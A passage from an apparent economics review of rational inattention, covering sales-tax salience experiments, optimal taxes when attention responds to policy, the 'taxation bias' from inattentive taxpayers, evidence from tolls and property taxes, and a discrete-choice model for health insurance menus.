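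Hébert and La'O also ask when a whole economy will react to something that has no effect on anyone's payoff, such as a newspaper headline that is correlated with θ and that people can learn about. With a cost per bit, people learn only about the action they would take if they knew everything, and they ignore the headline. With the Fisher cost, they learn about θ partly through the headline because this lowers their information cost. If θ and the headline are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.6, someone who wants to match θ and is very inattentive gives the headline 60 percent as much weight as θ. When everyone does this, the average action moves with the headline even if θ has not changed.

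Such volatility does not necessarily mean that the outcome is inefficient, because volatility and efficiency depend on different properties of the cost function. The headline has no influence if ignoring an irrelevant variable always takes less attention, a property that Hébert and La'O call partial monotonicity. Efficiency depends on whether the cost is invariant to the average action. Mutual information has both properties and the Fisher cost has neither. A third cost, based on Tsallis entropy, leads to volatility but still allows an efficient outcome. A regulator who sees markets react to an irrelevant headline therefore cannot conclude that people are too attentive or not attentive enough.

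These results guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that people will reach it. They also leave out any effect of the dispersion of actions on payoffs, which was the main source of inefficient learning in the work of Colombo and colleagues. In a comment on the paper, *Discussion of Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Non-Fundamental Volatility*, Caplin argues that attention costs are as fundamental as tastes and technology, and asks where economists could find macroeconomic evidence to measure them.

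### Insurance against one's own mistakes

The least realistic assumption in the welfare theorem is that people can insure themselves against their own inattention. In the theorem, a shopper who misreads prices and overspends receives a payment, financed by shoppers who happened to underspend, so each person has to meet their budget only on average across possible mistakes. No such insurance exists, and an insurer would struggle to check whether someone had overspent through inattention or by choice. The coconut economy doesn't need this insurance, but only because an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone there.

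For small, frequent purchases, the assumption may do little harm. In a version of the model where people shop many times, independent mistakes largely offset one another. As the number of trips grows, the shopper's final balance per trip goes to zero, but the final balance itself does not, contrary to what Angeletos and Sastry claim. If the mistakes on each weekly trip have a standard deviation of $10, the total after 2,500 weeks has a standard deviation of $500, or 20 cents per week. A person could absorb that with ordinary savings. Mistakes that persist, such as misunderstanding an electricity tariff for years, do not average out, and people buy too few houses for their errors on those purchases to cancel.

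When mistakes are large and uninsured, the market is generally inefficient even if attention costs are invariant. Suppose money becomes more valuable to people as they run short of it. Those who bought too many coconuts have less money left than those who bought too few. A slightly lower price would shift money from the second group to the first, which needs it more. No individual buyer takes this into account, but a planner could use the price to provide some of the missing insurance.

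This gives the government a reason to intervene even when there are no cognitive externalities and the accuracy of people's signals is fixed. If people instead choose how accurate their signals are, the size of the best intervention changes, because people take less care to avoid mistakes that harm them less, as in the gas example. Angeletos and Sastry leave the combined problem to studies of specific markets, where economists can ask how large the mistakes are and how well people can absorb them.

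## Sales taxes that shoppers can overlook

Most American shops add sales tax at the till instead of including it in the shelf price, so shoppers who go by the shelf price overlook part of what they will pay. Economists call a tax salient if buyers see it when choosing what to buy. They can measure attention to a sales tax fairly directly by comparing how demand responds to the tax with how it responds to the shelf price.

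*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment in a Californian supermarket. For three weeks, extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants showed the price with the 7.375 percent sales tax included. The amount that shoppers paid did not change, but sales fell by about 8 percent relative to similar products and other stores. A price rise as large as the tax would have reduced sales by roughly 7 to 11 percent, so most shoppers had been ignoring the tax. Most knew about it, though, and the median shopper in a survey knew whether it applied to seven out of eight products.

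The new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also studied beer taxes in American states from 1970 to 2003. Increases in the excise tax, which is part of the shelf price, reduced beer consumption by about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax. The gap persisted, so shoppers were not just slow to notice that the tax had changed.

### What an overlooked tax costs

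Suppose that an item sells for p, which is also what it costs to produce, and that the government adds a tax of t. A shopper with attention weight m buys the item if it is worth at least p + m·t to them. Shoppers who value it at slightly more than p go without, although it is worth more to them than it costs to make. If each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by D, the tax prevents D·m·t purchases, each worth m·t/2 more than its cost on average. The efficiency cost of the tax, which is the loss beyond the money that changes hands, is therefore ½·D·t²·m². When attention differs between shoppers, the average of m² equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

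efficiency cost = ½·D·t²·(mean² + variance).

The mean and variance are those of shoppers who are close to indifferent about buying.

This is the sufficient-statistics method, which evaluates a policy from a few measured responses without a full model of behaviour. The formula holds whether shoppers forget the tax, round it or misjudge it. Chetty and colleagues use a version with only the mean, which they infer from the ratio of the two demand responses. They assume that people choose correctly when prices include the tax, and that a tax affects welfare only through what people buy. The second assumption leaves out the effort of paying attention, which matters a lot.

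If every shopper gives the tax a weight of 0.25, its efficiency cost is one sixteenth that of a fully noticed tax. If instead a quarter of shoppers notice all of the tax and the rest notice none, total demand responds in the same way, but the efficiency cost is four times as high because some inattentive shoppers buy items that attentive shoppers value more. If supply is fixed, the price before tax adjusts until total sales are unchanged, and only the variance term remains. This is the same misallocation as in the coconut economy, and a standard analysis based on changes in total sales would miss it.

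### The case for hidden taxes

If attention is low and does not change, a government can raise money from an overlooked tax with little distortion, which argues for higher or less visible taxes. Goldin (2015), in *Optimal tax salience*, shows that a government could even do as well as with a lump-sum tax by combining a visible tax and a less visible one on the same good. A visible tax alone makes people buy too little of the good. A completely overlooked tax makes them buy as if they had not become poorer, which leaves them too little money for other things. The right mixture has an average attention weight of

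(income elasticity × budget share) / price elasticity,

where the elasticities are the percentage changes in demand when income or the price changes by one percent.

For a good that takes up 1 percent of spending and has elasticities of one, the ideal weight is 0.01. If shoppers notice a quarter of the tax at the till, the government should charge $1.32 at the till and pay a visible subsidy of 32 cents for each dollar it raises. Shoppers would then perceive 33 cents of tax and 32 cents of subsidy, a net tax of 1 cent. This policy fails if shoppers notice a larger share of the till tax as it rises, a possibility Goldin also analyses.

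### An experiment with triple taxes

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, tested whether shoppers are more attentive to a sales tax when it is higher. Their final sample had 2,998 consumers from the 45 states with a sales tax, and roughly matched American adults in income, age and gender. The consumers gave the highest shelf price they would pay for each of twenty household products, such as cleaning supplies. One group faced no tax, the second faced their home city's tax, and the third faced triple their home city's tax. All three groups then repeated the task for the same products without tax.

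The choices involved real money, because about a quarter of participants received a $20 budget and the experimenters carried out one of their decisions at a randomly drawn price. The instructions explained which tax applied but did not give the local rate, which averaged 7.3 percent.

Someone who would pay $10 without tax should accept a shelf price of at most $9.35 when the tax is 7 percent. If they still accept $10, their attention weight is zero. People's valuations drifted by an average of 42 cents between the two rounds, and Taubinsky and Rees-Jones used the group that never faced a tax to correct for this.

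| | Local tax | Triple tax |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 982 | 914 |
| Average attention weight | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Average, including those who failed comprehension checks | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Lower bound for the variance of the weight | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The first average is close to the 0.35 that Chetty and colleagues found for groceries, and it is more precise. Its standard error is about 0.1, whereas Taubinsky and Rees-Jones put the standard errors of the earlier estimates at 0.18 for groceries and 0.67 for alcohol. The main sample excludes the 29 percent of participants who misunderstood which tax applied. Including them lowers both averages, but the difference between them remains. Consumers also gave more weight to the tax on products they valued at more than $5, where the tax came to more money.

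Again, most people knew their local tax rate but failed to use it when setting a price. About half gave the rate exactly, and 85 percent were within one percentage point.

To measure differences between people, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked those who had faced a tax whether they would have chosen higher prices without it. Among those who faced the local rate, 6 percent answered yes, 56 percent "maybe a little" and 38 percent no. The first two groups' average weights on the tax were about 1.1 and 0.4, and the third group's was zero within the margin of error. The variance between the groups, corrected for differences in the prices and taxes they faced, is 0.13. This is a lower bound for the total variance because it leaves out differences within each group. It is about 70 percent of what the variance would be if everyone noticed either all or none of the tax.

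### What the 200 and 336 percent figures compare

When a sales tax triples from 7 to 21 percent, the perceived tax rises by 3.5 points if the attention weight stays at 0.25. If the weight rises to 0.5, the perceived tax rises by 8.75 points, from 1.75 to 10.5 percent. Shoppers notice half of the 14 new points, which accounts for 7 points of the increase. The other 1.75 points come from noticing more of the original 7 percent, so shoppers are partly responding to a tax they were already paying.

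The effect on efficiency is even larger. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items at $10 each and loses 100 sales for every extra dollar on the price. The next table applies the efficiency-cost formula to this shop, using the measured lower bounds for the variance and, in the last row, a weight that rises to 0.5.

| Assumption about attention | Cost at 7 percent | Cost at 21 percent | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
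| Everyone has weight 0.25 at both rates | $1.50 | $13.80 | $12.30 |
| Everyone's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | $1.50 | $55.10 | $53.60 |
| People differ, average stays at 0.25 | $4.80 | $42.90 | $38.10 |
| People differ, average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | $4.80 | $75.90 | $71.10 |

The figure of at least 200 percent is for the existing tax. Allowing for differences between people raises the tax's estimated cost from $1.50 to $4.80, compared with assuming that everyone gives the tax the average weight. The figure is a minimum because it uses a lower bound for the variance. It does not allow for sampling error, and at the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval for that bound, the increase would be 86 percent. At triple the tax, differences between people raise the estimated cost by only about 40 percent, because average attention is higher.

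The 336 percent figure compares two estimates of the added cost of tripling the tax, $53.60 and $12.30, both of which assume that everyone is equally attentive. (The exact ratio gives 337.5 percent, and the published figure reflects rounding.) The two percentages therefore measure different things and cannot be added together. If both calculations instead allow attention to differ between people, the response of attention raises the added cost from $38.10 to $71.10, or by 87 percent. An analyst who treats attention as fixed would still make a large error, but a much smaller one than the 336 percent figure suggests.

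Economists cannot estimate these numbers from standard demand data. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones prove that total demand never reveals the variance of attention. If attention rises with the tax, the ratio of demand responses also includes the extra attention that a higher tax attracts, so it does not reveal the average weight either.

The results also imply a limit on what hidden taxes can achieve. The average shopper overlooks 5.25 percentage points of a 7 percent tax and 10.5 points of a 21 percent tax. If attention kept rising at the same proportional rate, the overlooked part would peak at about 11 points, when the tax was 29 percent. A government following Goldin could therefore raise only about 11 percent of the price unnoticed. Even then, the hidden tax would fall short of a lump-sum tax, because shoppers who differ in attention would still buy the wrong items.

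### Does attention respond to the stakes?

Other experiments have not found that people pay more attention to larger taxes. Feldman, Goldin and Homonoff, in *Raising the Stakes*, compared taxes of 8 and 22 percent among 227 Princeton students and found no significant difference. But their sample was too small to rule out the effect that Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found in a larger experiment. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimated that the overlooked share at the low tax was 1.42 times the overlooked share at the high tax, and the 95 percent interval for this ratio in *Raising the Stakes* runs from 0 to 1.86.

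A study by Abeler and Jäger is harder to reconcile with the idea that people pay more attention to larger taxes. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones report that its participants under-reacted to complicated changes in an experimental income tax by about the same proportion whether the changes were large or small. Perhaps people pay more attention to a larger tax only when it is easy to calculate, as a single percentage is.

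The triple tax may also have attracted attention because it was unusual, in which case the effect would fade. But people may need time to change their shopping habits, which would make the long-run effect larger. Shoppers gave the tax more weight when products were more expensive, even though the tax rate was the same, which suggests that surprise is not the whole explanation.

Even so, attention rises by less than the usual theory predicts. Under the attention rule from the gas example, a weight of 0.25 corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio R of 1.33. Tripling the tax would multiply R by nine, to 12, and raise the weight to 0.92, almost twice the experimental estimate.

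Rules of thumb may explain part of this gap. Morrison and Taubinsky (2023), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, find that some shoppers consistently under-react to sales taxes and others over-react, and that both errors shrink when the stakes rise. This would happen if people guessed small taxes roughly but calculated larger ones. The average weight can be misleading in this case. If half of shoppers have a weight of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the average is one, although everyone is making a mistake. Higher stakes would improve their decisions without changing the average.

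### Whether the effort of attention counts

The calculations so far leave out the effort of noticing a tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones omit it because they have too little evidence to model it, and they point out that it is negligible for small taxes, but a tripled sales tax is not small. If shoppers choose sensibly how attentive to be, and their attention rises smoothly between the two measured weights, the extra effort in the shop example would cost about $29, on top of the $53.60 from distorted purchases.

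Economists disagree about whether the effort of paying attention to a tax should count in welfare. In *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (2020), Farhi and Gabaix treat the gap between the perceived price and the true price as a mistake that the government should account for and may be able to correct. Under rational inattention, there may be nothing to correct, as in the welfare theorem for inattentive markets.

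The dispute affects even a simple tax on pollution. Suppose that each item causes $1 of harm to others. A fully noticed tax should be $1, as Pigou proposed. If everyone notices a quarter of the tax, it has to be $4 for shoppers to perceive $1. When attention differs between people, Farhi and Gabaix show that the best tax is

harm × mean / (mean² + variance),

provided that attention is unrelated to the harm each person causes. With a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.13, this gives $1.30. If people notice either all or none of the tax, the variance is 0.19 and the best tax is again $1. Raising it further would make attentive shoppers buy too little without affecting the others. The confidence interval for the measured variance includes 0.19, so the experiment cannot show that inattention justifies any increase at all.

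In the following example, shoppers choose whether to notice the tax, and noticing takes some people more effort than others. A quarter of shoppers find noticing worthwhile when the tax is $1, and this share rises with the square of the tax. Losses are measured relative to an economy in which everyone notices a $1 tax without effort, and are scaled so that the loss with no tax is 100.

| Tax | Share who notice it | Loss, ignoring effort | Loss, counting effort |
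|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $1.00 | 25% | 75 | 88 |
| $1.50 | 56% | 58 | 121 |

A planner who ignores the effort that attention takes would choose a tax of $1.50, because the higher tax makes more people take the harm into account. If the planner includes that effort, a $1.50 tax is worse than no tax, and the best tax is $1. At $1, shoppers are as attentive as they should be, for the same reason that firms learned the right amount under the state-dependent subsidy for technology adoption.

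The same issue arises with taxes that raise revenue. Let Λ be the share by which a dollar is worth more to the government than to consumers, and let ψ be the price elasticity of demand. If everyone is equally attentive and attention is fixed, Farhi and Gabaix find that the best small tax rate is Λ/(ψm²). In the main text they also consider chosen attention, but without counting its cost. Their *Online Appendix for "Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents"* (2019) compares all three cases. When people choose their attention, the m² in the denominator becomes m² + t·m·m′ if the planner ignores the effort and m² + t·m′ if the planner counts it. Here t is the tax rate and m′ is the rate at which the attention weight m rises with t.

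The next table applies these formulas with an elasticity of one and a Λ of 1.25 percent, the value Farhi and Gabaix use. Attention rises from 0.25 at a tax of 7 percent to 0.5 at 21 percent, as in the experiment.

| Planner's assumption | Recommended tax |
|---|---|
| Everyone notices the whole tax | 1.25% |
| Attention weight fixed at 0.25 | 20% |
| Attention chosen, effort ignored | 9.0% |
| Attention chosen, effort counted | 6.2% |

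Most of the difference arises because attention responds to the tax, but counting effort lowers the recommended tax by almost another third. Advice that treats attention as fixed would also be unstable. If the government raised the tax to 20 percent and measured attention again, it would find a weight of 0.48 and recommend a tax of only about 5 percent.

Differences between people matter about as much as the response of attention. In a more exact calculation with fixed weights, Farhi and Gabaix find that these differences reduce the best tax from 20.3 to 7.3 percent. They estimate that chosen attention lowers the best tax by a factor of 1.6. This factor is smaller than the gap in the table because they compare two economies with the same attention at the best tax. The analyst in the table instead measures attention at a 7 percent tax and assumes it will be the same at 20 percent.

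The evidence does not settle how much of people's inattention is a mistake. Participants in the tax experiment could describe their own behaviour quite well, which suggests that many knowingly ignored the tax. But someone who forgets a tax saves no meaningful effort, and a reminder on the shelf could help them at little cost. No study here directly measures the effort of accounting for the tax. An economist who sees only purchases cannot tell whether a shopper forgot the tax or chose to ignore it, yet the best tax may differ between the two cases.

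### Hidden taxes and redistribution

People may also notice a tax when they shop but overlook it when they decide how much to work. *Ramsey Strikes Back* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2018) shows that such taxes can be useful for redistribution. If people were fully attentive and their tastes did not depend on their earning ability, a government should redistribute only through the income tax, because a tax on luxuries would discourage high earners from working as an income tax does and would also distort their purchases. But if high earners overlook the luxury tax when choosing a career or working hours, it discourages work less. The more of the tax they overlook, the stronger the case for taxing goods that the rich buy more of.

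Allcott and colleagues treat attention as fixed, but if a government relied on this result, high earners might start to consider a luxury tax once it became large. Moore and Slemrod (2019), in *Optimal Tax Systems with Endogenous Behavioral Biases*, argue that a complete analysis must let taxpayers' biases respond to policy, and they include policy instruments other than tax rates. A rule that shops must display prices with tax included would be one such instrument, but it could conflict with redistribution through overlooked taxes. Craig and Sher (2026), in *Tax Salience*, examine how requiring transparency affects what must be given up to achieve equality.

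## Income taxes when taxpayers choose how closely to look

In the simplest models of overlooked sales taxes, shoppers treat the part of a tax they miss as zero. People who don't follow the income tax closely are more likely to assume the rate hasn't changed. When the government raises it, they notice only part of the increase at first and adjust to the rest later. Boccanfuso and Ferey show in *Inattention and the Taxation Bias* (2024) that this delay tempts even a well-meaning government to set taxes too high.

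### The temptation to raise the rate

Suppose that people decide how much to work according to the tax rate they perceive, which is

perceived rate = x·(actual rate) + (1 − x)·(expected rate).

The attention weight x lies between 0 and 1. The expected rate is the tax rate people believe they face before they look. Let e be the percentage by which earnings rise when the share of income that people think they keep rises by one percent. The government wants as much revenue as possible.

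If everyone knows the rate t, a small increase dt raises an extra Y·dt in revenue from existing earnings Y. But earnings fall by e·Y·dt/(1 − t), so the government loses t times that amount. The gain equals the loss when 1 − t = e·t, so the best rate is 1/(1 + e).

Now suppose people are inattentive but expect the correct rate. A surprise increase of dt raises the perceived rate by only x·dt, so earnings fall by only x times as much as they would under full attention. At a rate of 1/(1 + e), the government would gain from a surprise increase. The gain disappears only when 1 − t = x·e·t, at a rate of 1/(1 + x·e).

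People eventually learn the new rate, and revenue then depends only on the true rate, whatever x is. A government that could commit would therefore still choose 1/(1 + e). Boccanfuso and Ferey call the difference between the two rates the taxation bias, after the inflation bias, in which a central bank's temptation to surprise the public leads to higher inflation with no benefit.

With e = 0.33 and x = 0.75, the rate is 75 percent under commitment and 80 percent without it. The table shows what happens when a government abandons the lower rate, if people expect each year the rate they perceived the year before. The formulas come from the working paper, Boccanfuso and Ferey (2022).

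| Year | Expected rate | Actual rate | Perceived rate | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | |
| 1 | 75.2% | 81.4% | 79.9% | +1.1% |
| 2 | 79.9% | 80.2% | 80.1% | −0.8% |
| Long run | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | −1.0% |

The gain lasts one year. In the long run, people earn 7 percent less than they did under the lower rate, and the government also collects less. Cutting the rate again wouldn't solve the problem, because people would at first notice only part of the cut and revenue would fall further.

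### When the bias arises

The same bias can arise when a government cares about welfare and redistribution instead of revenue, and when taxpayers differ. Boccanfuso and Ferey show that it arises only if people's expectations influence the rate they perceive and the actual tax influences what they expect. The resulting changes in behaviour must also not cancel out. Taxpayers don't have to understand the government's motives, since they can learn the rate from experience.

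If people always treated the part they missed as zero, their expectations would never catch up and there would be no bias. With the numbers above, the revenue-maximising rate would then be 100 percent with or without commitment. This absurd result shows how much the case for hidden taxes depends on what inattentive people assume. Such permanent ignorance seems unlikely for a tax people pay every year. Even for sales taxes, most shoppers knew the rate when asked.

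### When taxpayers choose their attention

Boccanfuso and Ferey then let taxpayers choose x at a fixed cost per bit. The result is the attention rule from the gas example, x = 1 − 1/R, where R is now proportional to

(uncertainty about the rate) × (response of earnings to the perceived rate) / (cost of information).

The model measures uncertainty as a variance. Nobody would check a tax rate they could predict perfectly, so the model adds small random differences between the rate the government intends and the one it implements.

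People lose only a modest amount by misjudging their tax rate. If e is 0.33, someone who earns $50,000 and faces a rate of 29.5 percent loses about $29 a year by misjudging it by five percentage points. The loss is proportional to earnings, so high earners have more reason to look closely at their rate. If the person earning $50,000 has an attention weight of 0.55, someone with the same information cost and tax rate would choose a weight of 0.78 when earning $100,000 and 0.10 when earning $25,000. Attention also rises with the tax rate, because at a high rate each additional percentage point takes a larger share of after-tax income.

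Boccanfuso and Ferey (2019) note in the first version of *Inattention and the Taxation Bias* that the taxation bias arises whether attention is fixed or chosen. People choose how closely to look based on the tax rate they expect, so a surprise increase comes too late to make them more attentive.

The next table compares three policymakers in the revenue example. Attention now follows the rule and equals 0.75 at a tax rate of 75.2 percent.

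| Policymaker | Long-run tax rate | Attention | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes attention stays at 0.75, cannot commit | 80.2% | 0.78 | 1.0% |
| Foresees the response of attention, can commit | 75.2% | 0.75 | None |
| Foresees the response of attention, cannot commit | 79.5% | 0.78 | 0.7% |

Knowing how attention responds lowers the rate by less than one percentage point, while being able to commit lowers it by more than four. A policymaker who wrongly took attention as fixed but could commit would also choose 75.2 percent, because attention does not affect revenue once people expect the right rate. In most of the earlier cases, the mistake was to ignore how attention responds, but here a government that understands this perfectly can still overtax if it cannot commit.

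Foreseeing how expectations will change helps much more. In an appendix to the 2022 version, the government knows that today's tax increase will shape tomorrow's expectations, and it values next year's revenue at 95 percent of this year's. With x fixed at 0.75, it chooses a rate of 75.5 percent, only 0.3 percentage points above the commitment rate. If it valued next year's revenue at half of this year's, it would choose 78 percent, so the taxation bias in this example is mostly a problem of short-sighted governments. Boccanfuso and Ferey estimate that the government would give up 11 percent of a year's revenue to remove the 0.3-point gap, but their formula counts the lost earnings and leaves out the extra revenue from the higher rate. Including both brings the figure below 0.1 percent.

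### The size of the bias in the United States

To estimate the bias for American income taxes, Boccanfuso and Ferey approximate the tax and transfer system by a single rate of 29.46 percent. They infer how much the government values redistribution by assuming that it set this rate without commitment. With that assumption, e cancels out of their formula, which becomes

bias = (1 − X)·t·(1 − t) / (1 − (1 − X)·t).

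Here, t is the current rate and X is average attention weighted by income. The weighting matters because the government gains little from surprising people who earn little.

The 2022 version assumes a simple average attention of 0.55 and finds a bias of 6.04 percentage points, so the best rate would be about 23.4 percent. These figures imply that X is about 0.73. If everyone's attention were 0.55, the formula would give a bias of 10.8 points.

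The estimate was 3.7 points in the 2019 version, but the published article gives a range of 3 to 8 points, which is the better figure to cite. In the 2022 version, raising average attention from 0.35 to 0.75 reduces the bias from 10.1 to 3.1 points.

None of the estimates behind the 0.55 directly measures attention to income tax. Two come from a study of how investors react to company earnings announcements, one from a survey of research on inattention in many settings, and one from extrapolating Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's sales-tax experiment to a 30 percent rate. The calculation also assumes that the government ignores how expectations will adjust. The result therefore shows how large the bias would be if the model were right, but it is not evidence that American taxes are too high. If the government were as patient as the one in the appendix, most of the bias would disappear.

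When the tax rate can vary with income, the bias is largest for people with low incomes because they are the least attentive. In a simulation, it raises the marginal rate (the tax on an extra dollar of earnings) by 9 percentage points for the bottom tenth of earners, 5 for the median earner and 2 for the top tenth. The welfare loss is equivalent to $73 of consumption per person per year, compared with $31 when everyone faces the same rate.

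### When underestimating taxes helps

Inattention can also raise welfare. People who underestimate their marginal tax rate work more, which offsets some of the harm that taxes do. Boccanfuso and Ferey use Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's estimate that Americans underestimate their marginal income tax rates by 19 percent on average, partly because many people apply their average rate to extra earnings.

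The table shows the welfare effects relative to full information, in dollars of consumption per person per year, when average attention is 0.55.

| Underestimation of the tax rate | Gain from underestimation | Loss from the taxation bias | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 153 | 28 | +125 |
| 10% | 88 | 34 | +55 |
| None | 0 | 40 | −40 |

The net figures are rounded separately. Underestimation of taxes determines whether inattention helps or harms people overall, but it barely affects the size of the taxation bias because it changes the best tax rates with and without commitment by similar amounts. As attention falls, the loss from the bias grows faster than the gain from underestimation, so very inattentive people can be worse off even if they underestimate their taxes.

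The loss of $28 also depends on how the government uses the extra revenue. Boccanfuso and Ferey assume that the government returns all of it to people in equal payments, so the added redistribution makes up for much of the lost efficiency. They estimate that revenue would be 13 percent lower without the bias. If the government wasted the extra revenue, the loss would be larger and could outweigh the gain from underestimation.

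### Do less visible taxes rise?

The idea that governments exploit hidden taxes goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1848. The economist Milton Friedman helped introduce income tax withholding in the United States during the Second World War, and later regretted it because it made the tax less visible and helped government grow. Most early studies compared places with more and less visible taxes, so they could not show whether visibility caused the differences between them.

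The switch from cash to electronic road tolls provides a better test, because drivers no longer have to count out the money. Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, compared tolls at 123 American roads, bridges and other facilities before and after the switch. Once about 60 percent of payments were electronic, tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than they would have been under cash collection. To check that drivers noticed electronic tolls less, Finkelstein surveyed 214 visitors to an antiques fair who had driven there on the Massachusetts Turnpike that day. Those who paid electronically were much less aware of what they had paid.

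This result has several possible explanations. Drivers responded less to tolls after the switch, so a government might have good reason to charge more even if it could commit. Toll increases also depended less on the election calendar, which suggests that politicians worried less about angry voters. Finkelstein considers explanations unrelated to visibility and finds them unlikely.

Boccanfuso and Ferey think the increase probably reflects a taxation bias. Drivers tend to slightly overestimate tolls, and in Boccanfuso and Ferey's model a government that could commit would then lower the toll as attention fell. However, this argument relies on a small error in drivers' beliefs and on a model of income taxes. A more direct test would compare the immediate response to a toll increase with the response several years later. If drivers reacted little at first but much more once they had got used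 to the toll, the taxation bias would be a good explanation. If they never reacted much, the higher toll might be the right one for raising revenue.

Property taxes allow economists to separate politics from efficiency. Many American homeowners pay the tax in one or two large cheques a year, but about half of those with mortgages pay through escrow, which bundles the tax with their mortgage payments. Cabral and Hoxby (2012), in *The Hated Property Tax*, find that homeowners with escrow know much less accurately what they pay, although they don't systematically underestimate it. Where escrow is more common, property tax rates are higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of escrow changes rates by about one standard deviation. (The abstract of the 2015 revision describes the change as a decrease, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper's own model predicts lower rates for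 more visible taxes.)

Escrow might be more common in places that would have high taxes anyway. To rule this out, Cabral and Hoxby use differences in how profitable escrow is for the banks that lend in each area. They count only banks that do most of their business elsewhere, so that local conditions are unlikely to have shaped those banks' decisions.

A buyer sees the property tax equally clearly with or without escrow, because lenders include it when they decide whether the buyer can afford the house. Escrow therefore should not affect the demand for houses or the efficient tax rate. Boccanfuso and Ferey see the higher rates as direct evidence of a taxation bias. But in their model, the government is tempted to raise taxes because inattentive people change their behaviour less after a tax increase. If escrow doesn't affect the demand for houses, the government doesn't have this temptation,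 unless owners with escrow are slower to move or to cut back on improvements. The evidence fits a political explanation better.

Cabral and Hoxby offer an alternative explanation. Local officials who want larger budgets choose which tax proposal to put to a vote, and poorly informed voters are less able to hold out for the rate they prefer. Taxes then rise even if voters are equally likely to err in either direction. Unlike the taxation bias, this explanation requires officials to want more spending than voters do. Both studies give good reason to think that making a tax less visible raises it, but neither shows that the inability to commit is the cause.

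### Voters who choose what to learn

Voters may also decide how closely to follow policy. Matějka and Tabellini, in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, study an election in which learning about the candidates' policies takes effort. Voters learn more when they have more at stake, when information is easier to get and when they are more uncertain to begin with. Candidates gain more from pleasing attentive voters, so voters with extreme preferences have more influence than they would if everyone were equally attentive.

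The model predicts that governments provide too few public goods and, because of the taxation bias, collect too much revenue. Both can be true if the extra revenue pays for transfers to particular groups who notice them. The model can also have more than one equilibrium. For example, a welfare programme can give poor voters a reason to follow politics, and their attention then gives candidates a reason to keep the programme.

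Elections seem unlikely to remove the taxation bias. Boccanfuso and Ferey point out that a voter with the same goals as the government would face the same temptation if put in charge. Voters also can't easily tell an opportunistic tax increase from a necessary one, because the government knows more about its spending needs. The bias is largest at low incomes, and elections might even strengthen this pattern if high earners follow tax policy most closely.

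Simpler taxes would help by making it easier to pay attention. In the revenue example, raising x from 0.75 to 0.9 lowers the rate without commitment from 80 to 77 percent. But a simpler tax might also stop people from underestimating their rates. On the working paper's central figures, giving everyone full information would remove the $28 loss from the bias but also the $153 gain from underestimation, leaving people worse off on average. Craig and Slemrod (2022) describe a similar trade-off in taxpayer education: people who understand the system make better choices for themselves but may pay less tax. Voters might still prefer a tax they understand, and these figures don't include that preference.

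Boccanfuso and Ferey suggest two ways to make commitment possible. An independent body could publicly report when the government departs from its announced policy, so that a surprise tax increase would damage the government's reputation. Alternatively, a patient fiscal authority could set tax rates, much as independent central banks set interest rates. In theory, an authority that valued future revenue as much as current revenue would choose the commitment rate without a promise. But it would have to decide how much to redistribute, and few voters would want to leave that decision to officials they cannot remove.

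## Restricting the menu of health insurance plans

A buyer who misjudges an insurance plan may choose the wrong one altogether, whereas misjudging a tax rate leads people to work slightly too much or too little. The theory therefore has to predict the probability that someone chooses each plan, instead of an amount. In *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, Brown and Jeon (2024) find that older Americans would gain if a regulator removed the worst quarter of their drug insurance plans, mainly because they would have less to research. In most models of demand, removing plans can only hurt buyers.

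Their model builds on a rule for how inattentive people choose among separate options, which Matějka and McKay (2015) derive in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

### The choice rule

A buyer must pick one of several plans. Plan i is worth v_i dollars. The buyer does not know these values but can acquire any kind of information about them, at a cost of λ per unit of mutual information. The unit is based on natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so a λ of $100 means about $69 per bit.

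A buyer who would pick the same plan after two different signals has wasted effort on telling the signals apart. We can therefore treat each signal as a recommendation to pick a particular plan. Let P_i be the probability of picking plan i when the plans have certain values. Let q_i be the plan's overall share, which is the average of P_i over all the values that the buyer thought possible before looking. The buyer chooses the probabilities to maximise the average of

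ΣP_i·v_i − λ·ΣP_i·ln(P_i/q_i).

The average of the second sum is the mutual information. It is zero if P_i always equals q_i, because the buyer's choice then does not depend on what the plans are worth.

Making plan i slightly more likely, for given values, changes this payoff at the rate v_i − λ·ln(P_i/q_i). At the optimum, the rate is the same for every plan the buyer might pick, since otherwise it would pay to shift some probability from one plan to another. P_i is therefore proportional to q_i·exp(v_i/λ), and the probabilities have to sum to one:

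P_i = q_i·exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j q_j·exp(v_j/λ).

Suppose two plans have equal overall shares, one is $200 better for a buyer, and λ is $100. The buyer picks the better plan with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. If the better plan's overall share is only 25 percent, the probability is 0.25·e²/(0.25·e² + 0.75), or 71 percent. Buyers who start out doubtful about a plan often fail to choose it even when it is the right one for them.

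If all plans look alike beforehand, the shares are equal and cancel out, leaving the multinomial logit, the standard model of choice among separate options. Economists usually justify this model by assuming that people's tastes contain a random element. Under rational inattention, the same formula describes mistakes. The difference matters for policy because a buyer who picks an apparently bad plan has an unusual taste under the usual interpretation, but is making an error under rational inattention.

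### Shares that respond to policy

The buyer also chooses the overall shares. Matějka and McKay show that the optimal shares maximise the average of ln(Σ_j q_j·exp(v_j/λ)). In the example with two plans, a share of 25 percent is optimal for a plan if the buyer initially believes it has a 31 percent chance of being the better one.

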